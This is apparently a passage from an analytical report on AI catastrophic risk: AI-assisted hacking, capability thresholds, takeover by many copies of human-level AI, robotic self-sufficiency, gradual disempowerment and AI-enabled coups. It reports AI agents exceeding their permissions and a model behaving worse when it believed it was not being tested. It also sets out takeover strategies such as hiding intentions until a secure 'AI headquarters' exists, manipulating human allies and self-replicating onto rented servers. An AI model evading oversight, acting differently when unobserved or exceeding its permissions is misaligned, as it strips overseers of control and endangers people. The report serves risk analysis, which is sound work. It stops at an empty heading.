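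Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the best closed models. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute had put the gap at six to ten months. But it cautioned that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If Haigh is right, OpenAI's refusals and account checks will protect the world from hacking at Astra's level for less than a year after its release.

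Any such head start will be short because AI is improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates of the longest hacking tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the tasks nearly six times as long after a year.

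### Real attacks in the autumn of 2026

Criminals were using AI agents in attacks before Astra-level open models became available. On 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models that they had bought from illegal resellers.

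None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and the centre believed that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents had an advantage over people because they searched faster and more thoroughly, learned at once from their failures, and cost little to run. An attacker could now find within minutes an exposed password that might have gone unnoticed for years. But the agents generated so much conspicuous activity on the networks they attacked that defenders could easily detect them. The centre warned that future versions might be harder to detect.

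One of these programs was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. In Britain, an AI-assisted attack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, Engadget reports. The centre's annual figures stop at the end of August, so they can't be used to measure the rise. In the year before that, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

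These attacks are far from a global catastrophe, but they fit the theory of uplift well. The AI provided only techniques that skilled criminals already had, but it let more people use them against more targets, so small weaknesses that had caused organisations no trouble for years became dangerous.

### How developers turn a scenario into a written threshold

AI companies publish policies that set out which AI abilities would require stronger safeguards. To write such a policy, a company starts with a scenario, such as a biology student who makes and releases a known virus. It then specifies who the attacker is, what the AI contributes and how bad the result could be.

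The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns teams with expert support and damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in May to describe the danger better. OpenAI set its levels in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

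| Developer | Biology and chemistry | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps novices create known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
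| Anthropic, lower | Helps people with basic technical training | No threshold in the February 2026 policy |
| Anthropic, higher | Helps expert-backed teams cause damage far worse than COVID-19 | No threshold in the February 2026 policy |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

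In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping novices and helping experts. This distinction matters because help for novices increases the number of people who can cause a known kind of disaster, while help for experts could make a worse kind possible. For computer attacks, OpenAI's higher threshold depends on what the model can do alone. Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its threshold, which is closer to what people care about but harder to measure, because it depends on how many attackers there are and how good the defences are.

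OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices by comparing it with the tools people had in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, many small improvements could add up to a great danger without any single model crossing the threshold.

The weak point in all of these policies is their reliance on imprecise words like "significantly". The novice trial took eight weeks and 153 people, and its results were consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. A company that has to decide about a new model within weeks can't rely on trials like that. Anthropic now admits that it can't specify in advance which tests will be decisive, and proposes that developers instead make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This is more honest than setting a precise but arbitrary test score, though it leaves more to the judgement of a company that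 wants to sell the model.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its strictest recommendations alone, because less careful rivals would then set the pace of AI development.

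### Tacit skill, materials and defenders

The trial partly supports sceptics about biological attacks, who say that AI cannot teach tacit skill through a screen, but the pattern of failures weakens their argument. Growing cells is a classic example of tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it, which surprised the researchers. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task. A better model could avoid these errors of knowledge, and the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. A lack of tacit skill probably does keep many novices from succeeding, but it may be a lower barrier than sceptics think.

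Materials are a stronger obstacle. The trial's organisers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to buy anything, set up the equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that without attracting attention. An AI could help with the planning, but it cannot make a supplier skip its checks. Governments can also tighten those checks without knowing anything about the latest model. The obstacle is weakest for people who already work in a well-equipped laboratory, and the trial offers no evidence about how much AI would help them.

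Neither obstacle does much to prevent attacks on computers. An attacker needs no special materials, and Zero Energy suggests that the best models now have much of the skill. The main hope is that defenders will use the same AI. In a two-week trial on a test version of the AI Security Institute's own research platform, its staff and several models found and fixed a number of real faults. Defenders can also examine their own code and settings, which an outsider usually can't, and companies such as OpenAI can give them the strongest models first.

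Even so, Martin reports that David Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A defender has to fix every important flaw without breaking the system, while an attacker may need only one. Haigh advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old machines that nobody can fix or monitor. A web company can do that fairly easily, but a water company whose pumps depend on twenty-year-old controllers may have to replace them, which could take years.

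Defending against a pathogen takes even longer than defending against a computer attack. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, but a new vaccine needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. A few months' head start therefore helps defenders much less in biology, and stopping an attacker before the release makes more sense than counting on a cure. RAND's researchers could not rule out that pathogens might cause human extinction, and a pandemic could end civilisation even if many millions of people survived.

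A computer attack would have to go much further than any so far to cause a global catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that a virus confined to one kind of target, such as cars or factories, would not cause extinction. They saw the greatest danger in one virus that could infect almost every kind of computer, or in many viruses released together and designed to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare, and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines. A surprise attack would leave no time for that. Most criminals have no reason to attempt one, since a ransomware gang, for example, needs its victims to have working banks so that they can pay.

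## Takeover by large numbers of human-level AIs

In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. To do this they need the ability to win and goals of their own that conflict with people's, whereas a criminal who uses an AI agent chooses the target for it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them. Writers on the subject have often assumed that only a superintelligence could.

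Karnofsky deliberately leaves out why AIs would want to fight humanity. He asks readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win. His conclusion is only about whether the AIs could win, so a reader can accept it while doubting that such AIs will ever exist.

### Karnofsky's argument

1. Training a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
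2. Whoever trains the first one will therefore already have enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money and do research, which makes still more copies possible.
4. The copies can coordinate with one another.
5. A coordinated population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could overpower it.

Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies for the next year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves,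 and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The total depends heavily on both assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, but he notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise the total, because she also expects training to take more computing power than he does.

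A rough estimate for today's language models is much lower. The cost of training a model grows with its size and the amount of text it learns from, while the cost of running it grows with its size and the amount of text it writes. For the price of training, a developer can therefore have the model write one to a few times as much text as it learned from. Suppose a model learned from 20 trillion words, and a person at work thinks 150 words a minute, or 18 million words in a working year. The model's output would then equal one million to a few million years of human work. Training that relies more on practising tasks than on reading would raise this figure.

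### Counting copies as workers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumes fewer but faster copies in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects the computers used to train what he calls "powerful AI" could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, five million copies would do the work of 50 to 500 million people.

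| Copies | People needed for the same work, at 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |

The table leaves out working hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that never stopped would do more than four times as much as the table shows. It also leaves out quality. Amodei's powerful AI is above human level, because it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Only his numbers and speeds therefore apply to Karnofsky's scenario.

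The conversion also leaves out time spent waiting, although Amodei acknowledges that the physical world may slow the copies down. Suppose a team needs 100 days to develop a new battery, and spends 60 of them thinking and 40 waiting for test results. AIs that thought 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in less than a day but would still wait 40 days for results, so they would complete the project only about two and a half times as fast. They could start other projects while they waited, but they would need more laboratories. The table is therefore a better guide to hacking, trading or writing software than to building weapons.

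Some tasks are also hard to divide, so five million copies of an AI could not write a short program five million times as fast as one copy. Critics of Karnofsky's scenario add that nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new researchers who all start work within a year, and that the researchers' inventions would still have to be tested, approved by regulators and manufactured. AIs in revolt would ignore regulators but would still need factories.

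### Switching off the servers

The copies would run on computers that people own, so people could defend themselves by turning the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". The AIs might use money, promises, lies or threats to win over human allies, who could own the site on their behalf. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. If they already operated a country's drones, they might be able to defend some territory, or make a deal with a government that would.

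A headquarters would be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity. On Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs, one modern AI chip could run very roughly ten copies on about a kilowatt, so a million copies would need about 100 megawatts. Any electricity company would notice a customer that large. But the site would look like an ordinary data centre from the outside, so inspectors would have to find out what the copies inside were doing.

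The AIs would be most vulnerable before the headquarters was ready. Each ally they recruited could report them, and each false record could give them away. Karnofsky responds that a large population would probably find some way through this stage. This is a reasonable guess about millions of skilled workers, but a weak argument.

Timing also matters for people, because AI becomes harder to switch off as they come to depend on it. A company can switch off a new AI in an afternoon if it still employs the staff who did the work before. If hospitals, banks and power companies had relied on AI for ten years, switching off every copy might itself cause a disaster, and a government would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

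Karnofsky argues that AIs could fight without bodies, which some people doubt, because they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for what they needed. Amodei points out that people already do a lot for others they have never met. For example, a factory that receives a design and a bank transfer may fill the order without checking whether a person sent them.

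### Would the copies act together?

Different companies and governments will own different AIs, and people might use loyal ones to stop disloyal ones. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but thinks it fails if AIs in general have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate. In that case, only the total strength of each side would matter. This is true, but it assumes that the AIs would all be on the same side, which the objection disputes.

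Amodei offers a better reason to doubt that rival AIs would keep each other in check. Developers use similar training methods, and most AIs may be built from a few base models, so they could all go wrong in the same way. If each of five million copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of turning against people, about 50,000 would turn, and the other 4.95 million could help catch them. If the copies instead shared a single model with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of them turned and a 1 per cent chance that they all did. The expected number of hostile copies is the same, but in the second case there might be no other copies left to help.

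A shared fault would not necessarily produce a shared goal. If every copy wanted above all to keep itself running, the copies would compete for the same servers. Amodei also doubts that AI models pursue only one goal. He says they pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, and can behave differently in different circumstances. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking AIs. But he expects some of the strange behaviour of AI models to be persistent and destructive, and he warns that even a small hostile minority of them might win if it used weapons that are hard to defend against.

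The AIs would also have to trust each other. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to one another. Critics have replied that a company's security staff could also write to them, posing as a discontented AI and asking about the plan. Any method that let AIs verify each other's intentions would make conspiracy easier, but it would probably also help people verify those intentions and supervise the AIs. Karnofsky has answered that nobody should take good supervision for granted, and that he would be extremely nervous if human survival depended on AIs failing to cooperate.

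The criticism makes a worldwide conspiracy among unrelated AIs look unlikely in the near future. It applies less well to copies of one model inside one company, which may already share files, instructions and a long-term project.

### Early signs of trouble

Karnofsky expects some warning signs that AIs have become dangerous but doubts that they would be enough for people to respond in time. In his scenario, people sometimes catch an AI stealing or exploiting a security hole, but the world goes on using AI because it is profitable. He compares the AIs to a population that mostly avoids hopeless attacks on its government but revolts quickly once it sees a real chance of winning.

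AI agents have already exceeded their permissions in real use, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Companies have continued to deploy agents, as they would in Karnofsky's scenario. But the same would happen if agents sometimes misbehaved but never conspired, so these cases are weak evidence about whether agents would conspire.

Tests before release may not settle the question either. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of Anthropic's safety tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

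Even so, the comparison with revolutions does not entirely favour the AIs. Many revolts fail, and governments that see one coming usually arm themselves. People would also have loyal AIs to help them, unless every model had the same fault. However, international rivalry could weaken the response. A government that feared falling behind might keep its AIs running despite the warning signs and move them to fortified sites with their own power stations, which the AIs could then use as a headquarters.

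### AIs that copy themselves and pay their own way

A takeover could also begin with one AI. Karnofsky argues that even a cautious world that runs only a few human-level AIs would be in danger, because most of the world's computers would be available to an escaped AI, with few other AIs competing for them. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more servers.

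The spread of such an AI would depend largely on whether each copy earned more than it cost to run. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 a month and earns $1,500. If the AI spends the whole surplus on new copies, their number grows by half each month. One copy becomes about 130 after a year and more than two million after three years. Growth is very unlikely to stay that fast for three years, because the copies would compete for the same customers. If each copy earned only $900, their number would shrink unless the copies stole computing power or money.

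The skills this scenario requires have developed unevenly. Breaking into computers is the most advanced, as the Zero Energy test and the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An open-weight model can easily copy itself, but a closed model would have to steal its own files from its developer and then find computers powerful enough to run them.

Earning money has been harder for AI agents. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, could not run a vending machine at a profit. She also thought that AI agents lagged behind people at learning on the job and at remembering flexibly over long periods, which would be serious handicaps in running a business for years. Models have improved a great deal since then, so her example may be out of date.

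An escaped AI would also have to stay unnoticed, and the hacking agents that criminals used in the autumn of 2026 were conspicuous. A population of copies could survive even if people found some of them. But the copies would probably use similar methods, so a company that learned to recognise one could look for the rest.

### Self-sufficiency as a second threshold

AIs that controlled the world might still depend on people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that if an AI killed everyone in a world like today's, it would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations that supply its electricity. AIs could therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive even after a takeover.

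Self-sufficiency would remove that reason. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly dropped dead. She describes what this would involve:

- Robots would have to maintain and repair the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
- To grow, the AIs could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips.
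- After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.
- Over a longer period they would have to invent replacements for materials that ran out, and protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms.

They would not need all of this immediately. They might get by for years with existing chips and scrap metal if they had enough robots to keep some power stations running and a factory that could build more robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests that the whole build-up might take about a year. That seems very fast, since people usually need several years to build one advanced chip factory. According to the same article, the infrastructure would grow to about the size of the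 world economy and could be difficult to hide.

An AI that wants to kill everyone and survive must first be able to sustain itself without people. An AI that did not care about its own survival could act sooner, and so could one that wrongly believed it was self-sufficient. An AI that served a doomsday cult might also destroy humanity without planning for what came afterwards. Dependence on people therefore gives some protection against extinction, but only from AIs that care about their own survival and can judge what they need for it.

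It gives much less protection against disempowerment. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Most people would survive such a takeover, at least while the AIs needed them.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots improved quickly during 2026, though they remained far from running an economy. In November Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order needed for each car, and it succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

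If that is the rate for each part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would make about 20 mistakes that somebody would have to correct. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said the remaining gap of 4 per cent would be difficult to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The model also runs on remote servers, which delays the robot's movements. People built the factory, supplied the brackets and would have repaired the robot if it broke.

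General language models can also control robots to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models steered a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only its own notes and code.

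*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports results for nine models. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano and working at a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of only five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt to lift a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. In a separate trial, the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

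The robot also had help from a separate program that kept it balanced. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

Robots can also improve without a more intelligent model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra controlled real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The average cost of the AI fell from about $164 to $13 per attempt. Four minutes is still slow for three bottles, but the experiment suggests that some apparent lack of ability comes from a poor connection between the model and the machine.

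Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress on five robot tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it acknowledges that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

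Good judgement in conversation may not carry over to a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on everyday situations, first in text and then in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. The result still suggests that a robot workforce could fail for reasons that written tests would not reveal.

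### How long AIs will need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was about 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

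They disagreed first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly the intelligence that controls them, which is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can heal, and a human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. He also doubts that progress will be smooth. He once visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

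Durability could matter as much as the number of robots. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, in ten years they would be making about ten million a year. Tens of millions would eventually be at work if each robot lasted ten years, but only about 200,000 if each broke down for good after a week. The 2026 results support Cotra on intelligence, because better models and control software brought large gains without new bodies. Lee's question about durability remains open, because simulated robots never wear out and the Mercedes-Benz trial was only a pilot.

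They also disagreed about tacit knowledge. Lee asked how long the world would take to restart its chip factories if every employee in the industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AIs on this work before then, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where the profits are huge, than for the many small suppliers the factories depend on.

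Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1 per cent of many jobs, such as fixing a machine in a mine or connecting cables in a crawl space. These tasks are scattered around the world, so a small group living in one place could not do them all. But he accepts that an AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI systems depend on. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions, who would be very hard for an AI to control and could stop it by refusing to work. If the number fell to a few hundred, an AI might be able to bribe or threaten them all.

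## Loss of human power when AI can replace workers and soldiers

AI systems still depend on many people, and so do governments, companies and armies. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, the organisation has to change what it is doing or stop working. People would lose that leverage if AI could do their work, even if no AI ever attacked anyone.

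The relevant capability threshold is substitution, which AI reaches in a particular job when the employer could carry on without the people who do it. Doing most of the job may not be enough. If software could do 95 per cent of train drivers' work, but only a person could deal with a fallen tree, a drivers' strike would still stop the trains. But the railway might need only 50 drivers instead of 1,000, and the other 950 would have no leverage.

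### Early versions of the idea

Turchin and Denkenberger describe an economy that no longer needs people, an idea they take from the writer Scott Alexander. An automated mine might sell metal to an automated robot factory, which would sell robots back to the mine, and this trade could continue with no human customers. Turchin and Denkenberger compare people to a species that dies out because competitors take over its habitat. Some people might live on a basic income, feel useless, and turn to addictive drugs or entertainment designed by AI. They would then die younger and have fewer children.

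Turchin and Denkenberger think this could make humanity an "endangered species" in about 100 years. That seems too fast. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and roughly 800 million people would still be alive after a century. Extinction would require something worse than low birth rates, such as machines taking the land and energy that people need to grow food.

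Turchin and Denkenberger also describe "computer totalitarianism", in which a worldwide surveillance system supports a single oppressive government. People might accept it at first as protection against terrorists or more dangerous AI. In one version, a very large AI merges with the government, and the state eventually no longer needs its people. Turchin and Denkenberger add that such a complex society would be fragile and could collapse completely.

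In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow loss of control he calls "going out with a whimper". AI that learns by trial and error is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can easily measure complaints and how safe people feel, so its AI might learn to suppress complaints and hide failures while crime stayed the same. People would correct some of these faults by choosing better measures. But as the systems grew more complicated, the corrections would also depend on AI trained to meet measurable targets. A country that stopped using such AI would fall behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

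### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if every AI did what its user asked, unlike in Christiano's scenario, where AI pursues the wrong targets. In their view, the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people to function. Voting and boycotts also help, but they work better when the people using them are indispensable.

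In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this link between work and spending in roughly the following way:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more tasks.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that do not.
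3. Workers and employers expect more automation, so they spend less on training people.
4. Money that once went to workers goes to the owners of AI, or to AI systems that control their own funds.
5. Companies make more of what these customers want and less of what everyone else needs.

Wages could be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Suppose a house takes ten tasks of one working day each, so 100 builders finish ten houses a day. If machines do nine of the tasks at almost no cost, all the builders can work on the tenth and finish 100 houses a day, and their wages may rise steeply. But if there are only enough machines for 50 houses a day, 100 builders will compete for 50 jobs and wages will fall, even though one task still requires a person. Once machines can do that task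 too, no builder can charge more than a machine costs.

People could also lose influence while their incomes grew. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year and people's total income by 3 per cent, they would be more than twice as rich after 30 years. But their share of the economy's income, if it had started at 100 per cent, would have fallen to about 1 per cent.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable to its citizens.

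*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but wrongly claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out, so they are a better example of wealth without political power. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969, probably because its institutions were already strong. It is only a partial counterexample, though, because it still needs its people's work and taxes.

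In culture, ideas that destroy their believers have usually died out. A cult that persuaded all its members to starve, for example, would soon have no members. If AI systems wrote, shared and read most content, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the text entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could easily imitate it.

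That example did little harm. The argument about culture is also weaker than the one about the economy, because people choose much of what they read and watch. If they preferred work that took their side, a small share of the world's AI might be enough to produce plenty of it.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society would rescue another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

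### A small group with loyal AI

Coups have usually required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They identify three main dangers:

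- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use AI that nobody else has to plan a coup, break into computers or design new weapons.

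A coup could begin with decisions that look ordinary. An army might buy AI-controlled drones because they are cheaper than soldiers, and set them to obey the head of state. Years later, a president who has lost an election could order the drones to surround the parliament. If officials resigned in protest, AI could take over their work the same day.

Plots would also become easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 82 per cent.

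*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI, and asks whether such systems could still allow for human disobedience. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties and rules against helping with coups. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage.

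A coup requires AI to replace far fewer people than gradual disempowerment does, because the plotters need to replace only those who could stop them. However, a coup in one country would not disempower humanity unless the new rulers also dominated other countries or similar coups happened in most of them. Even then, a few people would hold power, at least while their AI remained loyal.

### Many smaller harms

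*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control of the world. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her main scenario, the "perfect storm", combines several harms that AI can cause while people are still in charge. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists them as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These harms can make one another worse. For instance, false videos might make people distrust official warnings, so more of them would ignore a real one about a cyberattack on their bank.

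The timing of the harms matters as well as their size. Suppose each crisis lowers a country's ability to cope by 10 points, and the country regains 1 point a month. If a crisis comes once a year, the country recovers fully every time. If one comes every six months, it loses a net 4 points each time and is 80 points worse off after ten years, even though the crises are the same size. A drought or a banking panic might then make it collapse.

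The scenario is a reasonable account of how a society becomes fragile, but the claim that it could never recover needs much more support. Germany and Japan rebuilt their economies within a few decades of the Second World War, with help from abroad. A permanent collapse would require nearly every country to become fragile at about the same time, or the damage to spread from one to the next. Jedlička also objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes the danger worse, when people who see a crisis coming may protest, change the law or stop using the technology.

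*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as a single risk of gradual loss of control, but the two end very differently. An accumulative catastrophe leaves a broken society, while gradual disempowerment could leave a rich and efficient one that no longer needs people. Stronger power grids and banks would help prevent an accumulative catastrophe, but could speed up gradual disempowerment by making it safer to depend on AI.

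### Would narrow AI be enough?

Turchin and Denkenberger classify most of these scenarios as risks of narrow AI. They think people could lose their place in the economy even if superintelligence never arrives. They also suggest that narrow AI could help a nuclear power's secret service dominate the world, because it already has access to money, information and armed forces.

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants to watch 16 million people. Narrow AI systems that recognise faces and search messages could probably do much of that work. But a government would still need people to make arrests, guard prisoners and run the economy, so narrow AI would strengthen a dictatorship without making it independent of its people.

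Accumulative risk requires the least capable AI, because AI can spread false information or help with fraud without replacing anyone. Kasirzadeh says her argument also applies to narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular fields.

Gradual disempowerment probably requires AI with general ability. In the past, when a machine took over one task, workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking, including the thinking needed for new jobs that automation creates. Thousands of narrow systems together might have the same effect, but someone would have to connect them, handle unusual cases and build new ones whenever the work changed. If people did that, they would keep some power, though perhaps only a small group of specialists would hold it.

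### Jobs in 2026

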